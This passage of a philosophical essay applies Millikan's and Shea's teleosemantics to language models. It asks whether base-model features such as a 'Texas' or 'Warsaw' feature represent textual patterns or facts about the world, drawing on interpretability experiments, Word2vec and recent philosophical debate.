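But a consumer has to respond to the representation, and the loss doesn't respond to features. It depends on them only through the probabilities. Millikan's rule also requires selection or learning to fit the consumer to the producer, but developers choose the formula for the loss before training and it never changes during training. Similarly, starvation isn't a consumer of bee dances, even though colonies that find too little nectar starve in winter, which helps explain why bees have mechanisms for following dances.

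Even during training, the loss could never use a feature. This is a stronger reason to deny that the loss is a consumer of features than its absence when people use the finished model. On Millikan's theory, that absence isn't decisive, because functions come from history and the loss was present throughout the model's history.

The final vector's features affect how the training program corrects the head's weights. The program multiplies p − y by the rescaled final vector, which moves the row for the actual token towards that vector and the other rows away from it. However, it applies the same rule to every activation in every network, and training did not adapt the rule to any particular feature. Its role is closer to that of natural selection than to that of the bees. Treating the program as a consumer of features resembles what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which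 confuses a model's training objective with what the model does.

Correcting the mistake does not remove the problem it was meant to express. The loss still determines what counts as success for the components that do consume features. A neuron that reads the Warsaw feature has its weights because of their effects on the loss. Under the content rule, the feature's content therefore depends on what had to be true, when a component read the feature, for that component to help lower the loss in its usual way.

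It is fairly clear that for the prediction head to succeed, the text must continue with one of the tokens that the feature favours. The condition for success may be different for a component in the middle of the model, whose output goes to other components. The most proximate explanation of a bee's flight ends with the nectar, and the explanation of a middle component's success may likewise end before it reaches the next token, depending on what the component does.

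### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a feature of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model correctly completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A model could do this by memorizing a connection between the two cities, or by first identifying the state as Texas and then finding its capital.

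They found evidence of both an indirect route and a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. In the indirect route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and capital groups together activated features that raise the probability of "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the chain by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left the general capital group mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the group that promotes capitals made the model produce words that aren't capitals. In the most informative test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

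The consumer of the Texas features is whatever combines them with the request for a capital to produce features that promote "Austin". Millikan's rule requires a consumer to respond differently to different members of a set, and this one does, since California features in the same place lead to "Sacramento". The components that produce the Texas features are consumers of the Dallas features. The prediction head comes in only at the end, where it reads the features that promote "Austin".

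Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas chain in a replacement model, which approximates the original model's feed-forward networks with 30 million features that are easier to interpret and takes the attention patterns as given. They therefore did not identify which neurons and attention heads in the original read the Texas features. However, they made the suppressions and substitutions in the original model, and they regard the effects on its output as the most important check. They also estimate that the method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the chain shows that such consumers exist but not how common they are.

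The experiment shows that the consumer of the Texas features directly produces another feature rather than a probability, and that this feature favours the name of a capital. It doesn't settle what the Texas features are about. Their consumer could depend on Dallas being in Texas, on the writer believing that it is, or only on "Austin" tending to follow when words connected with Texas and capitals occur together.

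### Features with many readers

The lake example suggested that a representation's content can depend on how many consumers it has, because the content must help explain all their successes. The content of a feature like the one for Texas may therefore depend on whether it serves one task or several.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by finding a direction in the residual stream that the Jacobian lens associates with "France" and replacing it with the one associated with "China". They made the same replacement in several prompts asking for France's capital, language or continent, and the model gave China's instead. The vector thus worked as an input to different operations, rather than as an instruction to produce one particular word.

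The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 192 trials in total. The expected new answer became the model's top choice in 76 trials (40 per cent), or in 101 (53 per cent) when the exchange was twice as strong. Countries worked best and number words worst, and failures were more common when the original concept had been only weakly present. Both success rates are far above chance, but they leave many cases in which the model used either other features or features that the lens did not capture.

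A model could still use the same components to answer different questions, so Gurnee and colleagues also examined the weights. In the middle layers, feed-forward networks amplified directions found by the lens about ten times as much as random directions. These directions also connected more broadly to individual neurons than other directions, and a small group of attention heads passed them on to later positions. This is reasonably good evidence that many components read these directions, although strong connections in the weights don't guarantee that a component uses a feature in every prompt.

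Several components read the France vector, which rules out some narrow contents. If the vector represented that "Paris" is likely to come next, this would explain how the components that find capitals succeed, but not how those that find languages do. The remaining candidates are broader, and some are still about text, such as which words generally go with "France".

Other results show that a model can read the same information from different features for different tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped its vector for Spanish with the one for French. When they asked the model to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The components that continued the text must have read the language from other features.

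Widely read features may be unnecessary for most next-token predictions. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest of these directions at each position in ordinary documents, most predictions changed relatively little. Those that got worse included some that depended on the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. A sperm's tail has a function even though most sperm never fertilize an egg. Such a feature could likewise have a function, because its effects on a small share of predictions could explain why training kept it.

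Both studies used models that Anthropic had fine-tuned after training them on text, so neither shows directly what next-token prediction alone produces. But Gurnee and colleagues also compared a fine-tuned model with its base model, and found that fine-tuning made the contents of these directions reflect the assistant's point of view, for example its reaction to what a user has written.

### Whether training gives a component a function

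The discussion so far has assumed that the components of a language model have functions. In Millikan's theory, as Jacob explains in *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency* (2015), a trait's function depends on its continued reproduction. But the components of a language model don't have ancestors, because training starts with a single network with random weights and repeatedly adjusts that same network.

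Useful changes also arise differently in evolution and gradient descent. Mutations occur whether or not they are useful, and useful ones spread because of what they do. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, calculates the useful direction in advance. In the Warsaw example, −0.425 describes what would happen if a feature that so far contributed nothing began to contribute a little. The program would strengthen the feature because of effects it hadn't yet had, whereas Millikan's functions depend on what an item's predecessors actually did.

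This is a good objection to treating a feature's first appearance as a product of selection, but a weaker one to treating its survival that way. Once the feature affects predictions, every further example strengthens or weakens it. If "Gdańsk" follows about 7 per cent of the time and "Warsaw" the rest, these corrections cancel out on average when the feature has the strength it had in the table. If "Warsaw" stopped following, the program would soon weaken the feature. Many developers also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so weights that do nothing useful tend to fade. An explanation of why the trained model still has the feature must therefore mention how the feature affected past predictions.

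Survival of this kind is enough for Nicholas Shea, the philosopher who argued that Millikan's theory needs an input condition. In Williams's account of Shea's later theory, a kind of outcome counts as success if such outcomes helped, in the system's history, to create or reinforce the disposition that produces them. This can happen through natural selection, by contributing to the system's own persistence, or through learning from feedback. The last two don't require copying, and training on text is a straightforward example of learning from feedback.

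The difference between the two theories is clearest for a system without a history. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a human being that lightning accidentally creates in a swamp. On Shea's theory, Swampman's inner states have no settled content at first but acquire it as he learns from the results of his actions. The equivalent language model would be one whose weights came from a random number generator but happened to match those of a trained model. It would predict just as well, but at first its features would have no content on either theory. With further training, they would begin to acquire content on Shea's theory, but not under a strict requirement of reproduction, because training copies nothing.

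There is also a case within evolutionary theory for relaxing the requirement. Arthur (2026) argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that reproduction is only one way for selection to accumulate improvements. He imagines a lock with 23 letter wheels that must spell a particular phrase. Spinning all the wheels once a second until they spelled it by chance would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, it takes about ten minutes, and the single lock improves without having offspring. In Arthur's account, selection can accumulate if a system varies randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and the persistence of its present state resembles that of its recent states.

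Arthur includes neural networks among his examples, but gradient descent does not easily meet the condition of random variation, because the changes it makes are not random. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) suggests looking for the variation in the starting weights. A large network begins with many random patterns, and training amplifies those that reduce error while others diminish. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) gives a similar account, but notes that selection among growing nerve connections in animals works without anything as informative as a gradient. The comparison with evolution is therefore loose. When assigning functions, though, why a pattern stayed matters more than whether it arose at random.

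Millikan's own theory offers another route that still requires reproduction. The rat's aversion to soap derives its function from the inborn mechanism that produced it, and natural selection did copy that mechanism. Engineers have likewise copied gradient descent from project to project because it produced networks that performed well. The training procedure therefore has a proper function in the original sense, and the components it produces can derive their functions from it.

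The training procedure directly produces components that lower the loss. Engineers copied the procedure partly because good predictors turned out to be useful for translation and chatbots, but that usefulness is a further benefit of training, not the function of every component. Similarly, the function of a bee's flight is not to get the colony through the winter. The engineers' intentions don't give each feature a function either, since nobody at Anthropic planned the features for Texas.

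Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) conclude in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training meets the requirement for a selection process. This seems right for Shea's theory, and defensible for Millikan's if one accepts derived functions. Shea's theory gives the more direct explanation, because it relies on the feedback that shaped the component rather than on the history of a technique.

The mathematics of training also supports Millikan's requirement that producer and consumer be adapted to each other. In the simplest case, a producer with weight *u* turns an input *x* into a feature of strength *ux*, and a reader with weight *v* adds *vux* to a logit. If the gradient on the logit is *g*, the gradient on the producer's weight is *gvx* and the gradient on the reader's weight is *gux*, so each depends on the other component's weight. If *v* is zero, the reader doesn't use the feature, and training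 can't adjust the producer through that reader. Training also can't adjust the reader's weight if *u* is zero, because the producer then makes no feature. If both weights start at zero, neither ever changes, which is one reason developers begin with random weights.

Millikan describes a similar dependence between people who share a language. As *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains, she holds that words have stabilizing functions, effects that encourage both speakers and hearers to keep using a word in the same way. A speaker has little reason to use a word that gets no response, and training similarly does not reinforce a producer for making a feature that nothing reads.

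If components have functions, "lowering the loss" is too general a description of them. Every useful component of a model lowers the loss, just as every healthy organ helps an animal survive, and the heart's function is to pump blood because that is how it helps. The function of the components that read the Texas features must therefore include how they lower the loss, which is by favouring the right name when a text calls for a state's capital. The right name could be the name of the city that is the capital, or the word that writers put there. Mallory applies a consumer-based theory to the word vectors of an older, simpler system in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, and concludes that their content is textual.

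## The argument that prediction gives features only textual content

When a prompt calls for the name of Poland's capital, a base model favours "Warsaw", which is both the true answer and the word that most writers would put next. Some philosophers think that the model's training settles which of these its features are about. In Millikan's terms, their argument is:

1. Training strengthens, weakens or keeps a component according to its effect on the loss.
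2. The loss on an example depends only on the model's probabilities and on which token came next.
3. The condition under which a component succeeds, in the way that explains why training kept it, is therefore a fact about text.
4. A feature's content is the success condition of the components that consume it.
5. Every feature of a base model therefore has textual content.

Premise 2 describes the formula for the loss, and premise 4 is Millikan's theory. Premise 1 is close enough to the truth. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, is an exception, but it depends only on the size of the weights and adds no information about the world.

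The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which moves from what the loss measures to what explains a component's success. The same reasoning would imply that every mechanism in a bee has a success condition about descendants, and that the waggle dance is about future bees, because natural selection keeps a mechanism according to its effect on the number of descendants, which depends only on births and deaths. Millikan's theory avoids this result because the most proximate Normal explanation of a flight ends at the nectar. A defender of premise 3 therefore has to show that the steps explaining a component's success involve only text, not merely that they end in a lower loss.

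### Embeddings in Word2vec

Mallory defends textual content for a system simple enough to examine completely. In a lecture that Umeå University announced under the same title as his article, he used Word2vec as his example. Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced Word2vec in 2013. It was one of the first widely used methods for making embeddings, the vectors that a network learns for individual words, and it has no attention heads or fine-tuning.

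One version of Word2vec, skip-gram, learns two tables of vectors. The input table has a vector for each word, and the output table has a vector for each word as a neighbour of other words. The program pairs each word in a corpus with the words a few places to its left and right. It scores each pair by multiplying the first word's input vector by the neighbour's output vector, entry by entry, and adding up the products. It also makes false pairs by replacing the neighbour with random words. It adjusts the vectors to raise the scores of real pairs and lower those of false ones. After training, engineers usually keep only the input table, whose rows are the embeddings.

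The scores depend only on word counts and the number of false pairs, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a corpus yields a million pairs of neighbouring words. "Warsaw" comes first in 1,000 of them, "Vistula" comes second in 500, and "Warsaw" is followed by "Vistula" in 50. If the program makes five false pairs for every real one, and picks the random words in proportion to their frequency, it will produce about 2.5 false pairs of "Warsaw" and "Vistula". Real pairs of these words then outnumber false ones by 20 to 1, and the score that best separates them is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.

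Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved a general version of this result by showing that skip-gram's vectors are implicitly a compressed form of a large table, which records how much more often each word and neighbour occur together than they would by chance. In the example, "Warsaw" and "Vistula" occur together 50 times, a hundred times the 0.5 expected by chance. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* cites their proof as evidence that Word2vec depends on the distribution of words. *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment* (2019) likewise describes embeddings as abstractions over the distributions of words, whether engineers compute them from counts or train a network to predict.

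Millikan's theory applies quite easily to this system. The natural candidates for producer and consumer are the input table, which turns a word into its vector, and the output table, which uses that vector to score possible neighbours. Training fits the tables to each other, because the correction to each vector depends on the vector it was multiplied by. The output table can give good scores for "Warsaw" only if "Warsaw" occurs in the contexts its embedding indicates. This supports Mallory's conclusion that the descriptive contents of embeddings are facts about the contexts in which words appear.

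Mallory regards embeddings as pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe and direct. The directive part is presumably an instruction to the output table to give certain neighbours high scores. But this classification may not distinguish embeddings from other representations. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, the core claims of theories like Millikan's imply that all representations are.

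Mallory also distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. The embedding for "queen" is about the contexts in which that word appears, and its features are directions along which many words can differ. In an early demonstration with a different network, Mikolov and colleagues took the vector for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and got a vector close to the one for "queen". On a textual reading, the direction from "man" to "woman" could be about a difference between contexts, such as more frequent appearances near "she" and "her", rather than a fact about any single word or the property of being female.

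The example also helps explain why Mallory thinks embeddings meet Millikan's requirement of a systematic mapping. He argues that transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of their contents, as changes in the tilt of a bee's dance correspond to changes in the direction of the nectar. Moving from "man" to "woman" changes the vector in roughly the same way as moving from "king" to "queen", and the contexts that the vectors describe also change in roughly the same way.

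This argument is convincing for Word2vec, but it doesn't automatically extend to a large language model. A Word2vec embedding is one step away from the score, so it has no consumer like the one that used the Texas features to produce features for "Austin". Word2vec also gives "bank" the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, so its vectors can represent how a word is generally used but not what a particular passage is about.

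### A task within language

One defence that does cover large models starts from the task of the whole system. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that parts of a system get their functions from helping the whole do its job, so they represent what the system must keep track of to do that job. The job of GPT-3, a base model from 2020, is to continue text in a likely way, which requires information about the words "skin", "red" and "rash", but apparently not about skin. Butlin's worry is about the model's task rather than its lack of senses. A medical triage chatbot might also handle only text, but its job would be to find out what was wrong with a patient, and this could give it states that represent rashes.

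Butlin argues that GPT-3's correct answers to many trivia questions don't show that it kept track of facts, because likely sequences of words tend to match the facts. On this view, the model could name the king of England before John because it represented that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common, without representing anything about the two kings.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, similarly concludes that the activation vectors and features of base models represent co-occurrence statistics, though it gives a different account of fine-tuned models. It argues that language models have serious and neglected difficulties meeting the requirement of a suitable history of selection. It also argues that a system can understand without having states directed at the world, so it does not treat its conclusion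 as a judgment of the models' abilities.

"Co-occurrence statistics" is too narrow a description if it means only how often words appear together. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, but a good predictor assigns different probabilities to what follows each. A plausible account of the textual content of a large model's features would have to include word order, grammar and the subject of the passage.

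The overall task of a model also doesn't establish what each of its components depends on. A base model whose task is to produce probable tokens could still, as Williams allows, start from the real relations between countries and capitals. The task determines what counts as success at the end of the process, so premise 3 needs further support to show that every earlier component also depends only on text.

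Another response is to deny that training determines the task. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. On this view, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained only on next-token prediction. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function, even if nobody knows about it. The paper gives the example of Roman concrete, which withstands seawater because its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fractures. It maintains that forming those structures was the minerals' function even though the Romans didn't know about them.

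The paper prefers these "deployment functions" mainly because researchers study a model's features to explain how it performs the tasks people now use it for. That is true of much of the research, but deployment functions make a feature's content depend on who is using the model. If one company used a base model to answer geography questions and another used it to imitate badly informed letter writers, the same Warsaw feature could be about a city in one product and about a style of writing in the other. Anyone who accepts this has abandoned the historical functions that Millikan's theory relies on, and so has rejected premise 4 rather than shown that premise 3 is false.

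### The move to Kraków

Williams's example of the Polish capital gives premise 3 some support. If the capital moved to Kraków and writers didn't notice, "Warsaw" would be the wrong answer but would still correctly predict what they write. Bees that follow a dance to a mown meadow come home without nectar, but the change of capital wouldn't make the model's prediction any less accurate.

Suppose instead that Warsaw remains the capital, but a popular film convinces most people that Kraków is. They begin to write "Kraków" after "the capital city of Poland is", so a model that still favours "Warsaw" predicts badly. In both cases, the model's success depends on what people write.

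Williams looks at the history that stabilized the model's behaviour to decide whether its task is to name the capital or to predict text. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but it has this disposition because many of them were flies, or were nutritious. It therefore fails if it catches one that isn't food. Williams argues that each change to a base model's weights happens because of how probable a word is after the preceding words. Training therefore doesn't select against a likely continuation for being false or incoherent.

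The Kraków case is limited on its own, however, because the capital moves after training has ended, while functions in Millikan's theory come from the past. Throughout the model's training, Warsaw was the capital, and this was largely why people wrote "Warsaw". Someone could say that a model that still predicts "Warsaw" correctly after the move is like the hoverfly that the wind turned, and doesn't succeed by the Normal route. To rule this out, a defender of textual content needs an argument about the training itself.

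### The same corpus in a different world

The arithmetic of training provides one. In the simplest version, each step calculates new weights from the old weights and a batch of text:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ, xₜ)

Here θₜ is the model's weights after *t* steps, xₜ is the next batch of text, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is a small number that sets the size of the correction. The starting weights and the first batch determine θ₁. Then θ₁ and the second batch determine θ₂, and so on until the end of training. So the starting weights, the algorithm and the corpus, including the order of the batches, determine the trained weights.

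Now suppose that the world were different but the corpus were the same. Imagine a planet where Warsaw never existed, but where generations of hoaxers wrote exactly the text that people on Earth wrote, down to the last comma. A training program there, with the same algorithm and starting weights, would calculate the same loss at every step and finish with the same weights. In terms of probability:

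P(weights | corpus, start, algorithm, world) = P(weights | corpus, start, algorithm)

Once we know the corpus, the starting weights and the training algorithm, we can't learn anything more about the trained weights by learning more about the world. Philosophers would say that these three things screen off the world from the trained weights.

Screening off gives premise 3 the support it needs, because it concerns the history that gave the components their functions. It also fits Millikan's restriction to the most proximate explanation. Under that restriction, last week's rain is not part of the content of the bee's dance, because a gardener's watering would have had the same effect. Likewise, Warsaw helped bring about the text, but the hoaxers' text would have served just as well, so an explanation of why a component lowered the loss should mention the text but not the city. By contrast, Coelho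 Mollo and Millière tentatively hold that text prediction can select for states about whatever generates the text, most plausibly in domains with strict rules, such as board games.

### How the comparison with animals works

The same experiment gives a different result for frogs. Suppose we keep everything that a population of frogs sees the same, but replace the flies with specks of ash that look exactly like them. The frogs' eyes send the same signals and their tongues shoot out as before, but the frogs starve. A fly affects a frog's survival both by reflecting light into the frog's eye and by reaching its stomach. What the frogs see therefore does not screen off the flies from the frogs' survival.

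During training, nothing outside the text corrects a base model's predictions. The corpus supplies both the prompt and the token that the loss compares with the prediction. If a passage contains the false sentence "Warsaw is on the Danube", the training program treats "Danube" as the correct continuation.

The contrast is less clear for what an individual animal learns. A rat that eats soap and then falls ill learns to avoid the taste of soap. If we fix every signal that reaches its brain, including the taste and the nausea, the rat learns the same aversion whatever it ate. If this kind of screening off were enough to exclude the outside world from content, nothing a rat learned could be about food or poison.

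Millikan's theory can avoid this conclusion for rats, because the aversion derives its function from a mechanism that evolved when some foods poisoned the rats' ancestors. If a base model's features derive their functions from gradient descent in the same way, the defender of textual content must also claim that engineers didn't select gradient descent for dealing with the world. That claim is plausible if engineers kept gradient descent because it lowered the loss, but less certain if they kept it because people found the models useful, since some uses depended on true answers.

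It is also unclear where screening off should stop. Before training, a tokenizer replaces each token with an identification number. The same sequence of numbers would have the same effect on the weights whether people wrote the corresponding text or a machine generated the numbers at random. An argument that always prefers the nearest cause would therefore imply that features are about numbers in a data file, just as the rule of choosing the strongest correlation implied that they are about the previous layer's activations. The defender can answer that these numbers are the tokens in another form, so the content is still textual. But this answer makes it less clear that features are about text that people wrote outside the data file.

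### Which fact about text?

Even if premise 3 is correct, it leaves open which fact about text a feature represents. The simplest possibility is that the Warsaw feature represents that the next token is "Warsaw". It would then be wrong whenever a different token followed, but frequent errors would not rule this out, as the example of the beaver's splash showed.

However, the content that "Warsaw" comes next is the same at every strength of the feature, so it can't explain why training settled on one strength rather than another. In the earlier example, the corrections balanced at a strength that depended on how often "Gdańsk" followed instead of "Warsaw". This content is also too narrow for a widely read feature such as the France vector.

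Treating the content as a probability accounts better for a feature's strength. Suppose "Warsaw" follows a certain kind of passage 80 per cent of the time and "Kraków" follows it the other 20 per cent. A model that gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.8 and "Kraków" 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50. The loss rises to 0.64 if the model gives them 0.95 and 0.05, and to 0.69 if it gives each 0.5. Average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the actual frequencies, so a feature's strength could represent how likely a token is. The feature would then be wrong if the probability it indicated differed from the true one, which a single appearance of "Kraków" would not show.

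The true probability is hard to define, though. Most long passages occur only once in a corpus, so the frequency of any token after them is either zero or 100 per cent. The probability must therefore concern either a wider class of similar passages or the inclinations of the person writing this one. If it concerns the writer's inclinations, the content is no longer only about tokens and their statistics, and it begins to resemble discourse content.

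The remaining possibility is that the content is a pattern across the whole corpus, which is the kind of content that Mallory attributes to embeddings and *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* attributes to features. An embedding would be wrong on this view if it placed a word in contexts where the word does not occur, which could happen if training ended too early.

Whether an embedding is wrong can also depend on which body of text it is about. If a rare surname occurred in the training text only in recipes, its embedding might resemble those of foods. The embedding would then be correct about the training text but wrong about English in general. Ruyant offers another standard in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* He treats a whole language model as a model in the scientific sense and argues that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that its makers constructed,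 not the structure of natural languages or, directly, the world. If the same standard applied to embeddings, the surname's embedding would be wrong if the makers' idea of appropriate text included the surname outside recipes.

A pattern across a corpus is a more plausible content for an embedding than for a feature of a large model. Each word has its own embedding, and different embeddings can map to different facts about the corpus. But the Warsaw feature is active in some passages and inactive in others, while the facts about the corpus stay the same. Millikan's theory excluded oxygen from the content of the vervets' alarm calls for a similar reason.

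The most defensible textual content for such a feature therefore combines a general pattern with the passage at hand. The Warsaw feature could represent that this passage is the kind that tends to continue with words such as "Vistula" and "Polish". This content could help explain the success of many different components, and the feature's strength could indicate how strong the tendency is. It also allows for errors that correlation alone would not allow. If the feature activated on a report about the town council of Warsaw, Indiana, it would be wrong, because passages of that kind rarely go on to mention the Vistula.

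## The argument that successful prediction depends on the world

A feature might indicate that a passage is the kind that tends to continue with words such as "Vistula" and "Polish". Passages of that kind usually continue this way because their authors are writing about Warsaw, which is in Poland and stands on the Vistula. If this fact also belongs in the explanation of the feature's success, then predicting text could be enough to give a base model's features content about the world.

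### Why the text continues as it does

Suppose a feature is active when a passage concerns rain. A writer reports that it was pouring when Anna left the office, so she opened her umbrella. Just before the last word, a component that reads the feature raises the probability of "umbrella", which lowers the loss. This explanation mentions only words and weights. But the component kept its weights because it helped in many passages, by authors who had mostly never met and who described the rain in different words. Tokens alone don't explain why "umbrella" kept following such different openings. We can explain this by adding that rain makes people wet, that umbrellas keep them dry, and that writers report such things.

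Millikan's theory may still exclude these facts. The rain outside Anna's office seems to help explain why the word "umbrella" came next, much as last week's rain helps explain why there is nectar in the meadow. The planet of hoaxers supports excluding them, since the same corpus would have trained the same component on a planet without rain.

However, the comparison between that planet and the frogs was uneven. On the hoaxers' planet, the whole corpus stayed the same, including the tokens that the loss compares with the predictions. With the frogs, only what they saw stayed the same, while what reached their stomachs changed. An even comparison would fix only the prompt, and ask whether some other fact makes a difference to the next token:

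P(next token | prompt, other fact) ≠ P(next token | prompt)

If this holds, the component's success depends on the other fact as well as the prompt, just as whether a frog gets a meal depends on more than what it sees.

The weather outside Anna's office fails this test, because the same words could come from a truthful diary or a novel, and "umbrella" is about equally likely in both. An author's beliefs, however, pass it. Two travellers in Kraków might begin their letters home with the same sentences, although one of them thinks she is in Warsaw. She goes on to complain that she can't find Warsaw's Palace of Culture, while the other mentions Wawel Castle, which is in Kraków. Someone who knew what each of them believed could predict the letters better than someone who had only the opening sentences.

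A defender of textual content can answer that an author's belief is also just a cause of the next token. This is right for a component that only raises the probability of "umbrella", because that component succeeds exactly when "umbrella" comes next. It is less convincing for a feature in the middle of a model, which may help predict many different tokens.

### Two conditions and an argument from efficiency

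The most developed case for worldly content comes from Coelho Mollo and Millière. In the final version of their article, published in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026, they say that a state is about something in the world if it has suitable causal and informational relations to that thing, and if a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. Millikan's definition has no equivalent of the first condition, so her theory has to rely mostly on the second.

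Coelho Mollo and Millière's view of base models has developed since their first preprint, in April 2023. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, which discussed that preprint in 2024, took them to be sympathetic to the idea that text prediction alone doesn't connect a model to the world in the right way. In the June 2025 version, they argue explicitly that text prediction alone sometimes can, in limited domains. In their blog post about the published article, they still call this claim more tentative than their argument from fine-tuning.

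They think the first condition is easy to meet, because language reflects the world. Even word order reflects it to some extent, since people tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici".

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can save capacity by tracking the situation a text describes instead of memorizing sequences of words, because there are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations. Suppose that a corpus consists of three-sentence passages. The first sentence conveys whether it is raining, the second whether Anna is outdoors, and the third whether she has an umbrella. If each answer, yes or no, can be worded in 20 ways, each sentence has 40 possible forms, and there are 64,000 possible passages but only eight situations. A model could memorize what usually follows each of the 64,000 passages, or it could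 learn which answer each of the 120 possible sentences conveys and what usually follows in each of the eight situations.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite a proof that lowering the loss is equivalent to compressing the text. A program can store a token in about −log₂ p bits if the model gave it probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. They infer that the best way to compress text about a structured part of the world is to follow the causes that produced the text.

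This is a good reason to expect features that don't depend on a passage's exact wording, but a weaker reason to expect features with content about the world. The passages describe the eight situations in the example, and tracking those situations is just as efficient if every passage is fiction. The causes of a text also include its author's beliefs, which are more direct causes of the words than the weather is. Training also doesn't always find the most efficient solution, and as The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* notes, a model can predict sequences very well with a large collection of narrow rules of thumb.

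### Means and ends

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions, which are broader goals it achieves by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. They use "proximate" for the task of the whole model, whereas Millikan uses it for an explanation of how one consumer succeeds. If content about the world depended on a model's ultimate function, Millikan's rule would seem to exclude that content, just as the rule excludes the colony's survival through the winter from the content of the bee dance.

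It is also doubtful whether a base model has an ultimate function of this kind. The male hoverfly follows a rule about his retina in order to catch females, and the mechanism spread because it helped males do so. When a base model correctly predicts a sentence in training, whether the sentence is true has no further effect. The efficiency argument suggests the opposite order, in which a model tracks situations in order to predict tokens.

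Goldstein and Levinstein concede that training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world or the truth, but they argue that a model comes to represent the world as a means to its training objective. They offer five kinds of support for this view. One is the selective effect of training. The others are that a model's activations carry information about the world, affect its output, allow it to reason in familiar ways, and mirror the structure of what they represent.

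A component that is only a means to some further end can still have its own function and success condition, as the heart does in keeping an animal alive. If a component of a language model helps to lower the loss by working out what the situation is, its success may depend on getting the situation right. The argument that features represent the world therefore doesn't need to appeal to ultimate functions. But it does need the situation to be a real one, and training's selection of the component doesn't establish this, because training would also have selected a component that worked out what the text described.

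### Tasks within the text

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue from tasks implicit in the training text. Continuing many of the passages in a large corpus requires recalling a fact or solving a problem, and a model that learns to do this also learns to pick up a new task from a few examples. Given "Poland: Warsaw, Hungary: Budapest, Peru:", a base model will probably continue with "Lima". They cite an experiment in which the prompt paired colour words with their coordinates in a colour space, and the model had to work out the coordinates of other colours. In their view, such examples can set a standard of success outside language, and the model's activations adapt to that standard as it processes the prompt.

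The difficulty is that nothing corrects these activations while the model is running. They might still get their function from the mechanism that produced them, as the rat's aversion to soap does, if training kept that mechanism because it carried out tasks of this kind. But the loss measured success at those tasks by how well the model predicted the text, even where the text was wrong. The text also determines what the task is. After "Poland: Kraków, Hungary: Debrecen, Peru:", the best continuation is "Arequipa", because each city listed is the second largest in its country.

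Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the history of the text matters even where the words are the same. They imagine a model that has only predicted text but, by coincidence, has the same weights as a fine-tuned model. Features that get their content from fine-tuning in the fine-tuned model would lack that content in the other. By the same reasoning, a feature might be about Warsaw in a model trained on Earth but not in one trained on the planet of hoaxers. This shows that identical weights don't guarantee identical content, but not that the difference between the two planets belongs in the most proximate explanation of the feature's success.

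### Cojocariu's criticism

In his reply *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (journal issue dated 2023, published May 2026), Cojocariu argues that theories like Millikan's lose their force when applied to language models. He thinks they are convincing for frogs and bees because the world these animals deal with also selects them, so a frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry. Training selects a language model for producing adequate language, so one can still apply the theory, but the feature that made it convincing for animals is missing.

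Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. Fires are among the remote causes of a model's weights, because people who had encountered fires wrote about them. But a frog's detector stops responding when the fly leaves, and he finds no comparable connection between a model and a fire. He imagines settlers who bring a model trained on Earth to Mars. Their language soon changes, since "outside" now means a deadly vacuum and dust storms have replaced rain. The model still produces advice to step outside for fresh air, and will until someone trains it on the settlers' writing. He compares it to a map of Earth carried to Mars.

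The comparison helps his opponents more than he intends. A map of Earth still represents Earth, even though it is a poor guide to Mars. In Millikan's theory, content comes from past uses, so the model's failures on Mars don't show that its features were never about Earth. The model also has some connection to Mars. If a settler types that a storm has hit the dome, the storm helps activate the model's features. The bees in a hive have a similarly indirect connection to the nectar, which only the dancer has visited. The bees differ from the model in that they come home with nothing if the nectar isn't there.

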